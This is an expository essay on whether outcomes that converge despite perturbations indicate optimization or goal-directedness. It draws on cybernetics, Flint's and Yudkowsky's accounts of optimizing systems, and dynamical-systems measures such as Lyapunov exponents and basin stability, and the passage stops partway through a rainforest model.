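# Convergence of outcomes under perturbation as a sign of targeted optimization

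## What do convergence and divergence under perturbation mean?

Optimizing here means pushing some part of the world toward particular outcomes and away from others. Builders do this to a plot of land, and a thermostat does it to the air in a room. Researchers in several fields have looked for a way to recognize optimization from a system's behaviour alone. One proposal is to disturb the system and watch where it ends up. If the disturbed runs still converge on the same small region, then under this proposal something is targeting that region. If the runs diverge, so that small disturbances grow into large differences, the system is amplifying the disturbances.

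The idea has a long history in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. *Goal-directedness*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, uses the thermostat as its standard example and describes having a goal, at its simplest, as suppressing deviations from a fixed state. A more recent version comes from agent foundations, which studies in general terms what agents and goals are. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its tendency to move from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of target configurations despite perturbations. Both versions borrow ideas and most of their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time.

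### A room with a thermostat

In a simple model of a room, only the air temperature varies, and its value is the room's *state*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *STATE* reproduces the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's definition of a state as the numerical values of a system's variables at a given instant. The *state space* is the set of all states the system can be in. For this room it is a line of temperatures, and adding humidity as a second variable would make it a plane. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given start.

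Suppose that at each step the thermostat removes a tenth of the error, meaning the difference between the temperature x and the set point s. Then

next temperature = x − k(x − s), with k = 0.1.

If the set point is 20 degrees and the starting point is 15, the initial error is 5 degrees, so the first step adds 0.5 degrees and the second adds 0.45. The trajectory is 15, 15.5, 15.95, 16.355 and so on. Each step leaves nine tenths of the previous error, so after n steps the error is 0.9ⁿ times its initial size.

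A *perturbation* is a change that an experimenter makes to the system's state, at the start or during the run, to see its later effect. If we run the room once from 15 degrees and once from 16, the gap between the two runs shrinks by the same factor as the error. Since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12, the 1-degree perturbation shrinks to about 0.12 degrees after 20 steps, when the rooms are at roughly 19.39 and 19.51 degrees. The timing of the perturbation doesn't matter in this model. If someone opens a window at step 50 and the air loses a degree, about 0.12 degrees of that loss remain at step 70.

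The *outcome variable* is the feature of the final state that one compares across perturbed runs, which here is the temperature at the end of the run. *Convergence* means that the perturbed runs end closer together in the outcome variable than the perturbations set them apart, as happens in the room. *Divergence* means that they end further apart.

If left alone for long enough, the room approaches 20 degrees from any starting temperature, so 20 degrees is an *attractor*, a set of states that a system approaches from many starts and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor can include many states. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same regular swing from different starting positions, and the attractor is the whole cycle, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* explains. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system reaches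 a given attractor, much as a river basin is the land from which rain drains into a given lake.

The model room never gets to exactly 20 degrees, so "reaches" needs a careful definition. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define it as a limit. A start belongs to the basin if, for every margin around the attractor, however narrow, the trajectory eventually enters it and stays there. For a margin of a hundredth of a degree, the room that starts at 15 is inside from step 59 onward.

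### The doubling map

The doubling map, or Bernoulli shift, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4, then 0.8. *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (Klages, 2008) describes the map as a stretch, which doubles the length of the interval and pulls neighbours apart, followed by a cut, which brings everything back between 0 and 1.

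Two runs that start a millionth apart, at 0.1 and 0.100001, move twice as far apart at every step. After 10 steps the gap is still only about a thousandth, and the runs might look identical to a casual observer. After 18 steps the runs are at 0.4 and about 0.662, a gap of more than a quarter of the whole interval. Someone who knew the starting point to only five decimal places would by then have no idea where the run was.

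Better precision does surprisingly little to delay divergence. In a related map, 4x(1 − x), errors also double per step on average. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) reports that an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic, reaches macroscopic size after 53 steps. Writing the same formula as 4x − 4x² changes only the rounding, yet a computer that starts both versions from the same number soon gets different answers.

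The technical name for this behaviour is sensitive dependence on initial conditions. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives a standard definition: there is some fixed distance v such that, for every start and every margin δ, however small, another start within δ eventually gets at least v away. The definition requires only that *some* such neighbour exist. Some systems that are not chaotic also satisfy it, such as repeated multiplication by a constant greater than 1.

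The room multiplies gaps by 0.9 at each step, and the doubling map multiplies them by 2. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate along a direction. It is positive when they separate and negative when they approach each other. In these two examples, it is the natural logarithm of the factor, which is about −0.105 per step for the room and 0.693 for the doubling map.

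For most systems the factor changes from place to place, because it is the slope of the rule at the current state. One then averages the logarithms along the trajectory. Writing F for the rule and F′ for its slope, the exponent is the limit, as n grows, of

(1/n) × [ln|F′(x₀)| + ln|F′(x₁)| + … + ln|F′(xₙ₋₁)|].

Klages calculates the Lyapunov exponent for a map with slope 3/2 on the lower two thirds of the interval and 3 on the upper third. A typical trajectory spends two thirds of its steps on the lower part, so the exponent is (2/3) ln 1.5 + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.64. A system with several dimensions has several exponents, and nearby trajectories can converge in one direction while diverging in another.

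An exponent of zero is harder to interpret, because neighbours may stay the same distance apart or separate more slowly than exponentially. Klages (2015), in *Weak chaos, infinite ergodic theory, and anomalous dynamics*, describes systems with irregular motion in which neighbours separate this slowly.

### The claim, in two strengths

Convergence and divergence describe what happens to gaps. The proposal also links convergence to *targeting* and divergence to *amplification*. Targeting is steering outcomes into a particular region because it is that region. Amplification turns small differences into large ones without favouring any particular region.

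The best-known illustration of amplification is the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's question, in *Predictability* (1972), of whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz left the question open, though he thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was overwhelming. He also pointed out that if a flap can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur and at most change the order of weather events. A flap may therefore have an enormous effect without pushing the weather in any particular direction.

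Perturbation might distinguish optimization from other causes of large effects, which measuring the size of the effect can't do. Without its builders a house would not exist, and without the flap of a butterfly's wings a storm might not have happened, so removing either cause could change the world a great deal. But if someone takes down a wall of the half-built house overnight, the builders put it back in the morning, whereas a slightly different flap could lead to entirely different weather. An observer also doesn't need to know the target beforehand to use this test. Someone who had never seen the thermostat's dial could find the set point by starting the room at many temperatures and noting what temperature it settles at each time.

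The *strong form* of the claim is that outcomes converge if and only if something is targeting them, and diverge if and only if something is amplifying differences. This makes four implications, and a single clear exception to any of them refutes the strong form. The implication from amplification to divergence is nearly true by definition, provided that one measures the differences that grew. The implication from convergence to targeting is much more ambitious, because targeting is a claim about why runs end where they do, and measuring how close together they end doesn't establish the cause.

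Some systems neither converge nor diverge. For example, a rule that adds the same amount to every number at every step keeps the gaps between them the same. Under the strong form, such a system neither targets nor amplifies, which seems right.

The *weak form* is only the claim that convergence is evidence of targeting, meaning that convergence is more likely when something is targeting the outcome than when nothing is. Exceptions weaken the evidence but don't refute the claim. For example, if nine in ten targeting systems and three in ten other systems converged, observing convergence would triple the odds of targeting. If both kinds of system converged equally often, observing convergence would provide no evidence of targeting.

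### Four choices behind every test

A report that "the system converges" is incomplete without the perturbations, outcome variable, distance measure and time span the tester chose, because each choice can change the result.

Whether runs converge depends on what is perturbed and for how long. The room absorbs a single change in air temperature, but turning the dial up by one degree moves the perturbed run steadily away from the original. The gap is about 0.88 degrees after 20 steps and approaches one degree in the long run. With a draught that removes one degree at every step, the room is about 8.8 degrees colder after 20 steps than it would be without the draught, and the difference approaches 10 degrees. *The ground of optimization* accordingly grades systems by how many dimensions one can disturb and by how much. Its example is a self-driving car that can cope with being moved to another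 position on the road but not with changes to critical code in its computer's memory. Even systems that amplify perturbations do so selectively. John D. Cook's blog post *The other butterfly effect* notes that they are sensitive in particular ways and under particular circumstances, and can otherwise resist influence rather well.

Even with the same perturbations, whether outcomes converge or diverge can depend on which outcome variable is measured. The position of a run under the doubling map is a standard example of divergence, but its average position over a very long run tends to one half for typical starts, because such runs spread evenly over the interval. Lorenz expected something similar of the atmosphere, where weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than whole weather patterns. The choice of variable also matters in systems without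 chaos. After a small push, a satellite remains in its new orbit, so the difference in orbit size stays constant. But a larger orbit takes longer to complete, so with every circuit a satellite pushed into one falls further behind where it would have been.

How much two outcomes diverge depends on how distance is measured. Two numbers a millionth apart, one just below one half and the other just above, go to opposite ends of the interval from 0 to 1 when one doubles them and drops the whole part. Measured along a line, they are now almost 1 apart. If one joins the ends of the interval into a circle, a remedy Klages mentions in a footnote, they are only two millionths apart, twice the original gap. Absolute and proportional distance can also give very different results. Doubling 1 and 1.01 ten times, without dropping the whole part, gives 1,024 and 1,034.24. The absolute gap has grown about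 a thousandfold, but the larger number is still exactly 1% above the smaller.

Whether runs appear to converge also depends on when they are compared. The two runs that started at 0.1 and 0.100001 were 0.26 apart after 18 steps but only about 0.05 apart after 20, because the interval is too small for the gap to keep doubling. Comparing a single pair at a single moment can therefore mislead, and it is safer to compare many runs at several times. Forecast errors level off in a similar way. Lorenz reported that small errors in the coarse structure of the weather double in about three days, and that the growth slows as they become large. Over a long enough time, almost everything converges. If a house, its builders and their power supply were sealed in a chamber, every run would eventually decay into much the same uniform gas. To avoid this problem, *The ground of optimization* proposes either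 assuming an outside source of power or asking only where the system tends up to some stated time T.

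## Why would convergence be the mark of a target?

The argument for the convergence test is that something that keeps reaching the same end despite interference is probably responding to its distance from that end. For example, if someone takes down a wall overnight and the builders put it back, the blueprint seems to explain the new wall better than any account of who carried which brick. From the 1940s to the 1970s, researchers in cybernetics, biology and philosophy used this idea to give "purpose" a scientific meaning. Flint and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen have since restated it in terms of attractors.

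### Purpose as feedback

The earliest of these accounts is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It classified behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, and left the object's internal structure aside. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

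"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague and uses examples to narrow it. A clock is not purposeful, even though its makers had a purpose, because its movement has no specific final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because one can just as well fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself. The paper also gives an example from ordinary action, in which someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that end and doesn't command particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence.

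Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses *negative feedback*, meaning that its remaining error, or distance from the goal, controls what it does next. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the incoming signal and doesn't correct errors.) The model thermostat is about the simplest possible case, since each correction is a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The next temperature depends only on the current one and the set point, so the future doesn't have to act on the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between purpose and determinism.

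Feedback doesn't guarantee that a machine will reach its target, however. If the machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots, receives a larger error signal and overshoots further the other way. The model room does this when k is 2.1. If it starts at 15 degrees, it goes to 25.5, 13.95 and then 26.655, ending each step further from 20. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such machines to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

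They also allowed for purposeful behaviour with no feedback during the movement itself. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time to change it. The snake aims once, and many starting positions of the frog lead to the same result, but the snake can't correct for a frog that moves after the strike begins.

Some behaviours that use feedback also involve prediction. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Both can reach their targets, so convergence doesn't show whether a system predicts. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, makes the same point about living systems, which may compensate for disturbances and return to a state that keeps them alive without any internal ability to anticipate.

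### Plasticity, persistence and equifinality

Rosenblueth and colleagues explained purpose through a mechanism, control by error. Several later authors tried to describe the pattern such mechanisms produce, so that one could recognize it without knowing the mechanism.

In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff sought an account of goal-directedness that would apply equally to people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems (Okasha, *Goal Attributions in Biology*, 2022). His central concept was *directive correlation*, a match between a response and the circumstances it has to deal with. For example, a house loses more heat on a colder night and its furnace supplies more, so the house is equally warm in the morning. Heat loss and furnace output both depend on the weather, and in different weather they would have changed together to keep the morning temperature the same. On this account, goal-directedness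 depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which a single undisturbed run can't show.

In 1953, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasized *plasticity*, the availability of many routes to one end. Ernest Nagel, another philosopher, paired it with *persistence* in 1977. In Okasha's summary, a system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different pathways and from multiple starting points, and persistent if internal adjustments keep it on course despite outside disturbances. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%. A test for plasticity would start with people who had drunk too much or too little, while a test for persistence would disturb the balance while the body was already regulating it. Nagel took a further condition, "orthogonality", from Sommerhoff to exclude cases like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.

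The term *equifinality* came from biology and is associated with Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general systems theory. *Equifinality*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations, defines it as the ability of an open system, which exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings, to reach a characteristic final state from different initial states and in different ways. In a closed system, according to the entry, the initial state determines the final one, as in chemical equilibrium, where the final mixture depends on what goes into the flask.

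Suppose a water tank gains 10 litres a minute from a tap and loses a tenth of its contents every minute through a drain. It settles at 100 litres whether it starts empty or with 500, because at 100 litres the loss equals the gain. If we shut both the tap and the drain, the tank keeps whatever it had. The open tank obeys the same equation as the thermostat, with 100 in place of 20, because adding 10 and removing a tenth of the volume x is the same as removing a tenth of x − 100. Yet no part of the tank measures the level or stores a set point. Equifinality is therefore much more general than control by error, which makes it weaker evidence of such control.

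### A goal as an attractor

This tradition ended with several overlapping criteria but no agreed reason why they should go together. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen reviews five of them: equifinality, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and concerted action, in which the parts of a system work together toward the goal. He argues that all five can be explained by one assumption, that a goal is an attractor of a system far from equilibrium. Requiring the system to be far from equilibrium excludes the ball in the bowl.

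One can reconstruct most of the derivation from the definitions of an attractor and its basin. Every starting state in the basin leads to the attractor, which is equifinality. Different starting states lead there along different trajectories, which is plasticity. If a push moves the system to another state in the same basin, it still reaches the attractor, so the system is persistent. In a system with many variables, the attractor is a condition on all of them jointly, so the parts must change in a coordinated way to meet it, which is a kind of concerted action.

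Negative feedback is the least secure step. An attractor guarantees that deviations eventually disappear, but they may grow first. A pendulum with friction swings through its resting position and away from it many times before it stops. The order of explanation also changes. Rosenblueth and colleagues use control by error to explain why the torpedo reaches its target, whereas on the attractor view a system counts as having negative feedback if deviations die out, whatever the cause.

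An account of goals in terms of attractors is very general. Heylighen argues that suitable attractors arise spontaneously in complex networks of chemical reactions and produce self-maintaining "organizations". He thinks these show, in simplified form, what the earliest systems with goals may have been like and how life could have begun. A goal in this sense can exist without anyone having set it. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated patterns, attributes to him the view that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations don't push it out of its basin. *What does it mean to be an agent?* similarly identifies an organism's goal with the stable end state itself.

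### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* reached nearly the same definition starting from computer science. Flint asked what a computer program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team building a house, and answered that both belong to *optimizing systems*. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward one of a set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It keeps evolving toward the same target set despite perturbations.

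The target set has to be small relative to the basin. Otherwise, anything that stayed as it was would qualify as an optimizing system, including a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. Flint excludes the universe as a whole for the same reason, or at most calls it an extremely weak optimizing system. The universe moves toward maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set fills almost the entire basin.

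The target set can have many members, and a perturbation may change which one the system reaches, but the system must still end up in the same set. Because the basin is bounded, a large enough disturbance can end this tendency altogether, in which case Flint says the system "dies".

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It keeps an estimate x, starting from 1, and adjusts it to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that amount. The first slope is −4, so the estimate goes from 1 to 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3, the slope there is 84 and the next estimate is 2.916. The program still arrives at about 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint counts the computer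 running it as an optimizing system.

He says that the initial estimate can be any number, but the basin is smaller than that. The function has another minimum at minus the square root of two, and a run that starts at −1 ends there. A run that starts at 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Large numbers make the program overshoot, like the overcorrecting room. After an overwrite with 30, the next two estimates are −77.76 and about 1,802, and they keep growing. Starts between 0 and about 15.8 all lead to the square root of two. That is still a very broad basin for a single number, so the verdict holds, but the example shows that it is easy to overestimate a basin by trying a few convenient starts.

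For the house, Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, power, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. The basin consists of all arrangements of living builders and usable materials, and the target set consists of those in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. If someone moves materials or removes a wall, the builders still complete the house, so this too is an optimizing system. The system wouldn't recover if someone scrambled its atoms so thoroughly that no builders were left.

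His favourite case is a tree in a cube of space 100 metres on a side, with fertile soil and air. Whether the tree starts as a seed, a sapling or half-grown, the contents of the cube evolve toward a tree of the maximum size that its biology and surroundings permit. If someone cuts off a branch, the final arrangement of branches will differ, but the tree still grows to full size. Even a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. Whether the outcomes converge depends heavily on the choice of outcome variable, since two runs might well diverge in the exact positions of their branches even though they converge in overall size.

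Moving billiard balls fail Flint's test. If someone shifts one ball by a few inches while the balls are bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement, and Flint finds no dimension along which the table is robust. He is right about the balls' positions but not their speeds. Every perturbed run ends with all the balls at rest, and the states in which every speed is zero form a tiny subset of all combinations of positions and speeds. Under the definition as written, the table tends toward that subset despite perturbations. Flint's conclusion therefore depends on an unstated decision to describe outcomes by position.

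A satellite fails for another reason. Small pushes don't lead to chaotic deviations, but it doesn't return to its old orbit either. Later in the essay, Flint lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that nearby states move toward. This conflicts with his verdict, and the verdict is right, because neighbouring orbits around the Earth don't approach one another in the idealized case he describes.

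In these cases, Flint does not ask which part does the optimizing. The answer is obvious for a robot that moves a vase, and he calls such systems *dualistic*, but it is not obvious for the tree. Even the tree's DNA is not clearly the controlling part, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damage to a single copy hardly affects the tree. The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised a similar puzzle about whether the liver is an optimizer for money, since a person can't earn money without one. Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting, and that one should ask about the whole system instead.

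*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) raises the difficulty that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour can depend on what one defines as the agent. Flint's account avoids this because it doesn't require defining an agent, though someone still has to choose a boundary around the whole system.

Robustness, the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb, then becomes the main measure of an optimizing system. Flint describes the basin of a robust system as "deep and wide". *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) interprets the landscape metaphor for systems subject to random shocks, which can escape any attractor. A wide valley is easy to enter, and a deep one is hard to leave.

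Flint compares degrees of robustness by taking a ball in a valley and adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since flipping a single bit in critical code could disable it or even make it push the ball uphill. Flint calls the second possibility *retargetability*, meaning that a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while it remains an optimizing system.

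### Improbable outcomes and robust ones

Flint developed his definition partly as an alternative to a measure by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with an agent's preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred and asks how large a share of all possible outcomes they make up. For equally weighted outcomes,

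optimization power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

If 8 of 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, the optimization power is log₂(128), or 7 bits. Each additional bit means a target half as large.

Suppose the model room's possible temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, and those nearer to 20 rank higher. If the room starts at 15 degrees, it reaches about 19.39 after twenty steps. Temperatures at least that close to 20 cover about 1.2 of the 40 degrees, or one part in 33, which is about 5 bits. But an unheated room that happened to be at 19.39 degrees on a mild day would get the same 5 bits. The number measures how good the final state is and how rarely such a state would come up by chance, but not how the room would have responded if someone had opened a window.

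Robustness appeals to Flint mainly because it measures how a system responds to interference, whereas improbability measures where the system ended up. He also objects to having to identify an agent and its preferences beforehand, since many of the systems that interest him have no separable agent, which makes it unclear whose ranking to use. With robustness, one can discover the target set by watching where perturbed runs go.

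Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the essay, points out a drawback of using a target set. Improbability comes in degrees, but a system either arrives in the set or doesn't. Under Flint's definition, a system that greatly improves an outcome but just misses the target set gets no credit for the improvement. Kosoy thinks a utility function, which assigns a value to every state, is more natural for agents.

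The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. Yudkowsky asks when it is useful to call something an optimizer at all, since we could describe a coin that always lands heads by saying only that it always lands heads. He answers that the term is useful when we can disturb the system enough that we can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is very nearly the convergence test. He adds, however, that the criterion depends on what the observer knows, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human's every step and would have no need to mention goals.

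### From many routes to one cause

Yudkowsky's criterion also suggests an argument for treating convergence as evidence of a target. A complete list of the builders' movements could explain the finished house, but it would cover only one run. If someone had removed a wall, the builders would have moved differently, and we would need a new list for that disturbance and for every other one. The explanation that the builders compare the building with the blueprint and fix what doesn't match covers all the runs. Similarly, if a football kicked from anywhere in a stadium keeps ending up in the goal, as in an example from *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, its paths have little in common except where they end.

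*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* gives a leaf in the wind as an example of plain external cause and effect, because the leaf goes wherever the wind blows. The leaf's route fully explains where it lands, and a change in the wind changes both.

A made-up example shows how strong the evidence could be. Suppose an undisturbed run reaches some outcome, and nine runs with different disturbances all end in a band around it that covers 1% of the possible outcomes. If the disturbances scattered the runs independently and evenly over all outcomes, the probability of this would be 0.01⁹, or one in 10¹⁸. If a process corrected errors so that each run independently had a 95% chance of ending in the band, the probability would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

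This only compares error correction with even scatter. Passive settling, as with the ball in the bowl, would predict convergence just as well, so the nine runs are no evidence for error correction over passive settling. Similarly, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned against asking only how improbable the outcome would be without an optimizer. If every optimizer worth considering would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

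The variety of the disturbances matters as well as their number. A machine that faces only three kinds of disturbance could handle them with three stored responses and no sensitivity to error. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a web page by Heylighen's research group, argues that a preset repertoire of actions is unlikely to explain success against perturbations that nobody expected. This seems right as a practical guide, because a rule that corrects errors can handle new kinds of disturbance without the additions that a table of stored responses would need.

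Well-chosen disturbances can also identify which variable a system is keeping steady. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. In nature, light varies together with other things that matter to plankton, such as oxygen, so watching them undisturbed doesn't show which one they are responding to. Wright suggested varying the light artificially, which he thought would show that their goal is to keep its intensity roughly constant. He thought the behaviour's function was to maintain a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. Either way, the experiment would show what the plankton track but not why doing so benefits them.

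People already disagreed in the 1970s about how much one can conclude from this. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program guides it, and that feedback only makes it more precise. Nagel objected that we can't observe the program, so we must judge by something else, and he looked for a definition based on behaviour. Okasha finds this unconvincing because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. He is surely right about the logic, since doctors can diagnose an infection from a fever without holding that an infection *is* a fever. The argument from many routes supports the weaker claim that convergence is evidence of targeting. Showing that targeting consists in convergence would take a separate argument, and neither Nagel's objection nor the explanatory success of error correction provides one.

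### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

Kosoy makes a more technical complaint about Flint's definition. She argues that the condition about perturbations is redundant, because the definition already requires the system to evolve toward the target set from every point in the basin. A perturbation that stays inside the basin only moves the system to another such point. Without the redundant condition, the definition is the standard concept of an attractor. Flint is also unsure whether dynamical systems theory covers systems that converge along only some dimensions, which Kosoy calls completely standard.

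The argument is valid for a single perturbation, provided that "point in the basin" means the complete state of the system. Experimenters seldom control the complete state, and when they don't, the clause does matter. Suppose a cart measures its distance to a mark once and then rolls exactly that far. This is *open-loop control*, because the cart doesn't check its position as it moves. It ends at the mark from any starting position, so a test that varied only the starting position would find perfect convergence. But if someone nudges the cart forward by one metre as it rolls, it ends one metre past the mark. A cart that keeps measuring its distance, which is *closed-loop control*, would end at the mark in both tests.

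Kosoy could reply that the complete state includes the cart's stored value for the distance left to roll. Ordinary starts are special because the stored and true distances agree. The nudge makes them disagree, and the cart then misses, so the mark never had a basin in the full state space. This is correct and explains why the clause looks redundant in theory. In practice, a tester who can't see the stored distance has to interfere during the run to find out whether the mark has a basin, and the striking snake presents the same problem.

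Ongoing perturbations are another exception. The constant draught keeps the model room far below its set point, even though every state the room passes through is in the basin of 20 degrees. A system that can recover from each push separately may not recover when the pushes never stop. If one checks only where the system is at time T, as Flint suggests, a disturbance shortly before T may also leave too little time for recovery.

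The redundancy matters more for Flint's claim to have found something new than for the test. If an optimizing system is a system with an attractor, then the concept's value depends on what it clarifies, and Kosoy doubts that it clarifies agency. In her view, an agent can bring about an outcome in any of a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, which takes learning as well as optimization. If learning is left out, she argues, a study of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures.

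## How are convergence and divergence measured, and do the measures agree?

If an optimizing system is a system with an attractor, as Kosoy argues, dynamical systems theory already offers ways to measure how strongly it converges. The four relevant measures are the gap between neighbouring runs, the volume that a set of runs occupies, the share of starting states that reach an attractor, and the size of the target compared with its basin. All four indicate convergence in the model room. In other systems they conflict, and in a closed mechanical system the volume never shrinks.

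### Gaps between neighbouring runs

The model room has a single Lyapunov exponent, −0.105, because temperature is its only variable. With several variables, one can picture a tiny ball of starting states around a chosen run. As time passes the ball turns into an ellipsoid, longer than the ball in some directions and shorter in others. If rᵢ(t) is the length of the ellipsoid's i-th axis at time t, the i-th exponent is the value that

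(1/t) × ln[rᵢ(t) ÷ rᵢ(0)]

approaches over a long time, for a vanishingly small ball.

The exponents are a local measure because they rely on a linear approximation that holds only for small perturbations, as *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) points out. They also average over the whole run, which can hide large early growth. Suppose that at each step the next x is 0.5x + 10y and the next y is 0.5y. Both exponents are ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so all gaps eventually shrink toward zero. But two runs that start with the same x and 1 apart in y are 10 apart in x after one step and 5 apart after four. The gap in x doesn't fall below 1 until the eighth step, so a tester who stopped before then would report divergence.

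Contraction analysis, which the control theorists Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed in the 1990s, replaces the long-run average with a condition that has to hold everywhere. For a system dx/dt = f(x), let J(x) be the matrix of slopes of f at x, so that a tiny gap δ changes at the rate J(x)δ. If there is a positive number c such that

δᵀJ(x)δ ≤ −c|δ|² for every gap δ and every state x,

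then every tiny gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Large gaps must shrink too, because one can join any two starting states by a chain of tiny gaps, and every link in the chain shrinks. A local condition that holds everywhere thus gives a global result, that all runs converge on one another.

For a rule that works in steps, the corresponding condition is that each step multiplies every gap by at most some fixed number below 1. The room meets this condition because the factor is 0.9 at every temperature. The two-variable example does not meet it with ordinary distance, but does if we count one unit of y as 100 units of x. Contraction analysis allows such changes in the measure of distance, so it applies much more widely.

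### Volume and entropy

Instead of pairs of runs, one can follow a whole region of starting states and ask how much space it occupies later. A small region of volume V grows or shrinks at the proportional rate

(1/V) × dV/dt = ∂f₁/∂x₁ + ∂f₂/∂x₂ + … + ∂fₙ/∂xₙ.

Mathematicians call the right-hand side the divergence of f, but it has little to do with whether runs diverge, so "volume rate" is a clearer name here. The rate's long-run average along a trajectory equals the sum of the Lyapunov exponents. The rate is local, but one can add up its effects over a large region.

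In the room, volume is a range of temperatures. Starting temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees move to between about 17.6 and 22.4 after 20 steps, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to under 5.

Entropy measures the same change as a loss of uncertainty. Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* describes optimization as concentrating probability from a broad initial distribution into a tight final one. If the room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the range's width, plus a constant that depends on the units. Each step multiplies the width by 0.9, which reduces the entropy by about 0.15 bits, or about 3 bits over 20 steps.

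### The share of starts that arrive

A rate of return doesn't show how large a disturbance a system can survive. To measure this, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed *basin stability*. One chooses a bounded region Q of states to which disturbances might move the system. If B is the basin of the attractor, then

basin stability = volume of the part of Q inside B ÷ volume of Q.

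Basin stability is a global measure and is easy to estimate. Menck and colleagues draw T starting states at random from Q, simulate each one, and divide the number that reach the attractor by T. For a basin stability of S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T). With 500 runs, the standard error is below 0.023 regardless of how many variables the system has.

The room's basin stability is 1, since it returns to 20 degrees from every starting temperature. If the boiler freezes and fails for good when the room drops below 5 degrees, basin stability is 35/40, or 0.875, for starting temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees. It is only about 0.44 if they are spread evenly from −40 to 40 degrees. The Lyapunov exponent at 20 degrees is −0.105 in every case, because tiny perturbations never reach the temperature at which the boiler fails.

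Menck and colleagues found the same mismatch in a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Forest cover C, a number between 0 and 1, changes at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC above a critical threshold. Below the threshold, the trees no longer draw enough rain to sustain new growth, so the rate is −xC and the forest dies out. The healthy forest settles at C = 1 − x/r, and small disturbances shrink at the rate r − x.

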